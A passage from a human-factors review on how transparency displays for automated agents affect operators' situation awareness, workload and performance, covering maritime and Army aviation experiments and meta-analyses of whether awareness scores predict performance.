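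In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator with optional "transparency layers", which presented an AI system's reasoning as labels, diagrams and simulations. Measured with SAGAT freeze probes, the layers did not raise awareness uniformly across the three levels of situation awareness. Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, but the IMPACT students showed that people may not benefit most from the display they like best.

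They also noticed that navigators tended to decide more passively, leaving more of the judgement to the system. Similarly, in the vehicle experiment, people with a more transparent aid checked its advice less. This would be a worse problem at sea, because the navigator's job is to catch the agent's mistakes. Neither maritime result shows how well navigators would catch those mistakes. Testing that would require planting wrong manoeuvres among the right ones, as the IMPACT and RoboLeader experiments did.

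Van de Merwe is also an author of the Madsen paper, so the two experiments are not fully independent. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a later paper on the same job, concerns contrastive explanations, which give reasons for choosing one manoeuvre over another. These might be quicker to read than a full account of the agent's reasoning, because they answer only the question the navigator is likely to ask.

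### Army pilots and automation that takes over tasks

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, recommended that automation explain its decisions to pilots, especially when control passes between pilot and machine. The laboratory then tested this advice in an experiment with 24 rated Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*).

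The pilots did four tasks at once on a desktop simulation. They put out warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on target with a joystick and balanced the fuel in two tanks. An adaptive system estimated their workload from a computer model of the tasks. The system took over a task, or suggested taking one over, when the estimate rose above an upper threshold. It gave a task back, or suggested giving one back, when the estimate fell below a lower threshold. It scored 80% on most tasks, about as well as a novice or slightly better.

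Each pilot completed four 10-minute blocks, which combined two displays with two kinds of handover:

- The opaque display had only the switches for automating each job. The transparent display added a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds.
- In a voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the pilot decided. In a forced handover, the system made the change itself.

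The panel also let pilots change, to some extent, how the system made decisions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of information. The panel explained when the system would act, which is simpler than explaining why a route or plan is good.

Each block included SAGAT freeze probes, with one question each on perception (the current pattern of warning lights), comprehension (which jobs had been automated in the previous round), and projection (how many seconds remained until the next workload question). The table gives the average scores out of 100.

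| Display and handover | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, forced | 62 | 70 | 21 |
| Opaque, voluntary | 51 | 85 | 36 |
| Transparent, forced | 66 | 57 | 72 |
| Transparent, voluntary | 60 | 82 | 54 |

On average across the two kinds of handover, the transparent display made no significant difference to perception (63 against 57). It lowered comprehension by 8 points (p = 0.006) and raised projection by about 35 (p < 0.001). The SAT model did not predict the fall in comprehension. The panel may have drawn the pilots' eyes away from the tasks themselves. Eye tracking gives this some support, since pilots with the panel looked back less often at the tracking and fuel tasks.

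Most of the loss in comprehension came with forced handovers. Pilots who operated the switches themselves scored about 20 points higher on comprehension than pilots whose system acted alone, a much bigger difference than the display made. People more easily remember which jobs are automated when they decided to automate them. This fits the older finding that people lose awareness when they only watch automation, and suggests that giving operators a part in the decision can improve comprehension more than explaining it to them.

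The size of the projection gain is doubtful. In the block with the opaque display and forced handovers, the mean score was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.41, which is what results if 5 of the 24 pilots scored 1 and the other 19 scored 0. The standard deviations in the other three blocks were much smaller, between 0.14 and 0.24, so pilots may have answered fewer or different projection questions in the opaque, forced block. The 18-point gain between the two voluntary blocks is more trustworthy. The panel also projected workload a few seconds ahead, which may have helped pilots answer some of the projection questions.

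The pilots rated their awareness about the same with both displays on the SART questionnaire. Vogl and colleagues would have missed both the loss in comprehension and the gain in projection if they had used only this questionnaire.

### What the panel cost the pilots

The next table averages the workload and performance measures over the two kinds of handover.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
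| NASA-TLX after the block (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rating every 30 seconds (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Pupil size, change from rest | +9.3% | +5.6% |
| Warning lights score | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Radio score | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| Tracking score | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Fuel score | 80.1 | 78.4 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Neither workload rating differed significantly between the displays, nor did pupil size or heart-rate variability. The pupil measure is better than most in this literature because the researchers measured each pilot's pupils at rest with both displays to allow for screen brightness. If a pilot's ratings of any two blocks correlated at about 0.5, the 95% interval for the NASA-TLX difference runs from about 3 points lower to 2.5 points higher with the transparent display. On that assumption, the experiment is evidence against more than a small rise in felt workload.

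After correction for the number of tests, only two differences in the table were significant, the warning lights score and multitasking efficiency, and both favour the transparent display. The multitasking gain seems overstated, since the average of the four job scores rose only from 69.8 to 71.1. There are no separate response times because the software combined speed and accuracy in the scores for the lights and the radio.

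Vogl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transparency increased workload and harmed multitasking, and that the opaque display improved comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default for Army aircraft. The comprehension scores support the recommendation on handovers well. The averages also match the claim about comprehension, but they contradict the claims about workload, multitasking and projection.

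The workload claim probably comes from misreading reversed signs. The researchers combined ten measures into one test, which showed that the displays differed (p = 0.002). Beforehand, they reversed the signs of the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. Multitasking efficiency therefore appears as −0.63 for the opaque display and −0.80 for the transparent one. The opaque display's higher number means higher workload, but the discussion treats that display as the better one. An error in the averages could also explain the contradiction.

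They did not reverse the awareness scores, but the same problem occurs with projection. In their weighted mix of the awareness measures that best separates the two displays, projection has a negative weight and the opaque display scores higher. This implies worse projection with the opaque display, which matches the averages and their conclusion that transparency supported projection. Until somebody reanalyses the data, the averages are a better guide than the summary, and the averages don't show that the panel added workload.

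Transparency had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098). Pilots spent less time looking at the automated fuel task when they had chosen to hand it over, which the researchers interpret as better-calibrated trust. But the automation was equally reliable in every block, so the experiment can't show whether trust followed reliability. When the system acted on its own, pilots may have looked more just to find out what it had done.

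### Do the student findings hold for experts?

None of these studies compares experts with students on the same displays and reports the two groups separately. The closest evidence on workload comes from the US nuclear regulator's test facility. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes experiments in which students and expert operators used simulated control-room interfaces under a method called "equal but different". The method produced comparable cognitive demands in both groups, which suggests that students can help identify workload problems. The finding does not show that students can stand in for experts in tests of awareness, because what people learn from a display depends on what they already know.

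Trained operators may still be new to the system being tested. The Army pilots were experts at flying, but they learned the four-job simulation and its automation on the day. The reactor crews did something closer to their normal work, using a simulated plant with automation that carried out procedures. A 2024 experiment with three transparency displays for metro trains recruited 32 people who had completed their driving training, but they were only 20 to 23 years old. None of these studies tested people who had used one particular agent for years, which is the experience that Lyons thought might change how people rely on it.

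With that caution, the workload finding holds up best. Students mostly rated fuller displays as no more demanding, and so did the navigators and pilots. Navigators again took longer when the display added reasoning, as one would expect from the SAT model. The awareness findings are less consistent. Navigators understood the agent better, the Madsen participants improved unevenly, and the pilots improved in projection but lost some comprehension. The gain in projection resembles the result of the squad-member experiment, where the screen also contained a forecast.

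Trained operators still seem to benefit from transparency displays, but perhaps from different information than novices do. A navigator who knows the collision regulations can read "giving way to the ferry" and infer which rule applies. A student would also need to be shown the rule, and would take longer to read the display. Experiments with students may therefore overestimate how much text trained operators need and how long they would take to use it.

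### Harder traffic and more jobs

Complex traffic and extra jobs make work harder in different ways. In the ship experiment, complex traffic made the agent's decisions harder to follow. The display helped navigators follow them, but complex traffic still raised their workload and slowed them down. The pilots had difficulty dividing their attention among four jobs. A panel about the automation could not do that for them, and it gave them one more place to look.

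The pilots' ratings and scores did not worsen, so the panel did not overload them. But the blocks lasted only 10 minutes, and Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not reproduce the stress or stakes of a real mission. They recommend further tests in better simulators and in aircraft.

Many supervisory jobs have the opposite problem. A metro driver may watch the train run itself between stations for minutes at a time, and a display that announces the next change a few seconds ahead could bring the driver's attention back in time. But some predicted dangers never materialise, and drivers who see several false warnings may start to ignore the forecasts. A ten-minute session with a reliable forecast would not reveal this problem, which would appear only after weeks of use.

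## 2021 to 2026: do higher awareness scores mean better performance?

With the workload panel, the Army pilots scored higher on projection questions but did their four jobs hardly any better. Designers want operators to be better informed mainly because they expect them to work better as a result. Since 2020, researchers have several times pooled the evidence on how closely awareness scores are related to performance.

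The correlation r measures the link between awareness scores and performance, and runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if people who score high on awareness perform no better or worse than others, and 1 if awareness scores predict performance perfectly. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

### A weak link or a moderate one?

Bakdash and colleagues (2021) collected 678 correlations between awareness and task performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The pooled correlation was 0.26, so awareness scores were associated with only about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). None of the ten measures had an average correlation much above medium.

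The correlations also varied widely, with a plausible range for individual effects of −0.15 to 0.60. This range reflects differences between tasks, measures and studies rather than uncertainty about the average, which is clearly above zero. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with that spread, about one setting in ten has a negative correlation and about one in ten has a correlation above 0.5. Most of this variation was unexplained, so a designer can't tell in advance whether the correlation will be negative, weak or strong where a new display is used.

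Bakdash and colleagues conclude that the link is weak on average, that raising awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories of situation awareness may need revising. All six researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, where much of the transparency research took place. *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, a preprint by the same team (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), had reported a correlation of 0.24 from 492 effects in 38 papers, so doubling the number of papers hardly changed the estimate.

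The newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026, *Ergonomics*), found that awareness was "moderately positively associated" with performance. It covers 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and 265 effect sizes.

The two results probably differ less than their labels imply. A correlation of 0.26 is close to the conventional medium value, and Bakdash and colleagues call it weak partly because the theories treat awareness as critical to performance. A reader without that expectation could reasonably call it moderate.

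The analyses also selected their evidence differently. Bakdash and colleagues examined only the link between awareness and performance, and took almost nine correlations per paper. Yuan and colleagues took about three effects per study, and these covered both performance and seven factors that might affect awareness, so their estimate for performance rests on fewer than 265 effects. Taking fewer results per study can raise the average if studies report their strongest results most prominently, though that may not have happened here.

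Yuan and colleagues explained some of the variation they found using six moderators (study features that might change the size of an effect). But these moderators concerned the links between awareness and the factors that affect it, so they don't help predict when better awareness will go with better performance.

### How a third estimate came out so much higher

Endsley's synthesis reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT freeze probes, 0.41 for SPAM real-time queries and 0.53 for questions asked at the end of a trial. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) examined how Endsley had calculated these averages.

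Endsley had averaged only the positive correlations that were significant or nearly so (one-tailed p below 0.10). The typical paper had 24 participants, and with that many a correlation had to reach about 0.27 to be included. A study of that size that found exactly the pooled value of 0.26 would have been left out.

Endsley also gave each paper a score for how well awareness predicted performance, and a paper earned the full score if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that, if the true correlation is 0.29, a paper with 24 people and one correlation has a 41% chance of a significant result. With three correlations, the typical number, the chance of at least one significant result is 79%. Papers that test more correlations are therefore more likely to earn the full score, even when the link is no stronger.

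When Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, with a plausible range of −0.19 to 0.66. About 222 of the 241 were below Endsley's average. Bakdash's team used a multilevel model because correlations from the same paper are not independent.

Endsley applied the filter because "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures", which is fair. Knowing where the escort vehicle is should not predict how quickly an operator answers the radio, and including such pairs lowers the average. But an analyst has to decide which pairs are relevant before looking at the results. Filtering by p-value keeps irrelevant pairs that happened to correlate and drops relevant ones from small studies.

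Even 0.29 may be too high. Bakdash and colleagues found 139 further correlations in 14 papers that researchers had evidently tested but either left out or described only as non-significant. Ten papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as measurements of different people, which makes results look more certain than they are.

### The dispute over probes

A weak correlation could mean that awareness matters little or that the questions measure it badly. The meta-review *Measuring Situation Awareness* helps separate these possibilities by examining whether tools measure awareness (validity) and whether they give consistent scores (reliability). It draws on 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools.

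| Type of measure | Validity | Reliability | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze probes, mainly SAGAT | The most evidence, mostly favourable | Inconsistent | No harm to performance or workload in 11 studies |
| Real-time queries, mainly SPAM | Predict performance, but scores also correlate with workload | No evidence | Harm to performance or workload in 6 of 15 studies |
| Self-ratings, mainly SART | Mostly unrelated to probe scores; closer to confidence | No evidence for SART | Little, since operators answer afterwards |

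There is little good evidence on the reliability of freeze probes. One of the reviews looked at five SAGAT studies, and only two reported on reliability. Their results were positive, but the evidence was of low quality. In a study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the questions in a test agree, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low agreement is less worrying here than in a personality questionnaire, because someone can know a truck's speed without knowing its destination. A better check would be to test the same operators twice in similar missions, and the meta-review calls for more work on reliability.

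Endsley has answered the main objections to freeze probes with evidence. The studies that checked did not find that people with more working memory score higher, as they should if the blank screen turned the probe into a memory test. Stopping the simulation did not harm performance in the studies that tested it. Endsley objects to SPAM because operators can put off a question until they are less busy.

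Endsley also argues that SAGAT works better when researchers use it properly. In the 64 studies that froze the scenario, analysed the scores by question or awareness level and had enough participants, it detected the expected difference 94% of the time, against about 85% in all 152 studies. Larger samples help any measure detect differences, which weakens this comparison. Bakdash and colleagues add that Endsley's sensitivity scores used the same "at least one" rule as the scores for predicting performance. At the 5% level, a study that tests three awareness levels has about a 14% chance of at least one false positive, and a study that tests ten separate questions has about a 40% chance. The rule favours whichever method asks more questions, which weakens the case for preferring SAGAT to SPAM because of its higher detection rate.

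The critics' more basic objection is that asking operators questions can change the awareness being measured. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that stopping a simulation to ask about something may prompt people to recall it, or to treat it as important, when they otherwise wouldn't have. Unchanged performance doesn't rule this out, since the questions could alter what operators know without altering how well they do. Sarter and Woods also doubted that awareness is a single thing, and called it a label for a variety of mental activities.

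Scoring SAGAT answers is objective, but choosing the questions takes judgement. Two researchers can write different tests for the same task, and published studies may use better questions than most testers would write. The meta-review also notes that SAGAT closely fits Endsley's three-level theory, so studies that take the theory as their standard will tend to favour SAGAT. It still recommends SAGAT as current best practice and asks researchers to publish their questions.

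Two further studies support the view that freeze probes measure something real. In *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, 16 fighter pilots flew simulated air combat with SAGAT stops. They were least accurate and most overconfident on projection questions, and both projection scores and overconfidence predicted whether they survived the mission. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), an index of engagement from brain recordings (EEG) predicted SAGAT scores in 29 people, even after allowing for workload, task difficulty and performance, but a measure of blood flow in the brain did not. Sixteen pilots are too few for a precise estimate, and an engagement index may reflect general attention, but neither result would be likely if SAGAT answers were mostly guesses.

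### What a gain in awareness would buy

The pooled correlation gives a rough prediction for a transparency display. If awareness scores rise by some number of standard deviations, the predicted gain in performance is that number multiplied by r:

predicted gain in performance = gain in awareness × r

If a display raises awareness by half a standard deviation, a medium gain and roughly the size found in the squad-member experiment with 60 people, the predicted gain in performance is 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13 standard deviations. For operators who make 14 good decisions out of 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the display would raise the average to about 14.3. An operator who had been average would do better than 55% of people using the old display.

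The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last column shows how many people per group an experiment with two separate groups would need for an 80% chance of detecting the change in performance.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Predicted change in performance (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Bottom of the 2021 range | −0.08 | about 2,800 |
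| 0.26 | 2021 pooled average | 0.13 | about 930 |
| 0.46 | Endsley's filtered average | 0.23 | about 300 |
| 0.60 | Top of the 2021 range | 0.30 | about 175 |

None of the transparency experiments described so far had as many as 175 people per group. Experiments this small can find a gain in awareness but miss the performance gain expected from it, even where awareness does help. Experiments in which each person uses both displays need fewer people, but given the pooled correlation they would still need several hundred.

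The estimate could be too low if probe scores are noisy. Random error in individual scores weakens the correlation but largely cancels out in group averages. If half of the variation in scores between people were noise, the predicted gain would double to 0.26 standard deviations. Nobody has established the share of noise for the probes used in transparency studies.

The same calculation can be used to estimate how much awareness would have to rise to explain a given performance gain. In the first RoboLeader experiment, giving the reason for a detour reduced wrong acceptances by about two out of six, or a little over one standard deviation, judging by the reported confidence interval. At the pooled rate, awareness would have had to rise by about four standard deviations to produce that gain alone, or by two on the more generous assumption about noise. Since giving the reason did not significantly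 raise awareness at any level, it must have improved decisions mostly through something the awareness questions did not measure. Likewise, if the large accuracy gain in the meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens was about 0.8 standard deviations, it would take an awareness gain of about three to explain it.

### From correlation to cause

All these predictions assume that when a display raises an operator's awareness score, performance improves as much as we would expect from comparing people whose scores naturally differ by that amount. There are several reasons to doubt this.

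Some people are better at the whole job. Among the 16 fighter pilots, those who scored well on a test of mathematical reasoning also tended to answer the projection questions well. If reasoning ability improves both the answers and the flying, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other, and a display that supplies the answers will not improve a pilot's reasoning.

A demanding mission can also lower both awareness and performance. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people used unmanned vehicles for an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. Busy operators may have too little time to follow the situation or do the task well.

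Performing well may also raise awareness scores. A convoy supervisor who has just worked out why a detour is a bad idea will find it easier to say why the convoy is on its current road. The problem is worse with self-ratings, because people who did well tend to rate their awareness more highly afterwards.

Transparency displays make awareness scores harder to interpret, because part of a gain can come from reading the answers off the screen. In the pooled studies, operators mostly had to gather and combine information themselves, and that effort may be what correlates with good performance. Higher scores from reading a display may not bring the same benefit.

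People may also fail to use what they know. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) recounts a study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' SAGAT scores, but their mission performance remained disappointing. The pilots had not fully adapted their tactics to what they could now see, and the researchers lacked good measures of combat performance. Similar problems may explain some of the null performance results in transparency experiments, where people usually have an hour or two with a new display.

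The relationship between awareness and performance may also be curved. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) report such a curve for teams in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. If so, the same gain in awareness improves performance more at some starting levels than at others, and a single correlation will overstate the benefit for some operators and understate it for others.

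Some study designs better test whether awareness improves performance. *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (2018) treats awareness as a state that changes during a task, so a change in one person's awareness should predict that person's later performance. Following the same people over time controls for stable differences in ability, and measuring awareness first makes it less likely that good performance caused high awareness. However, a busy period could still lower both.

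An experiment could go further by controlling what operators learn. Two groups would use the same planning agent, and each would see an extra line of equal length about the mission. One group's line would report something that affects the next decision, such as a change in the river's depth before a truck has to cross. The other group would see a fact that is true but irrelevant to that decision. Both groups should then do better on a freeze probe about their own line. If only the first group made better decisions, the experimenter could attribute the improvement to what those operators knew rather than to the extra attention that a fuller screen attracts.
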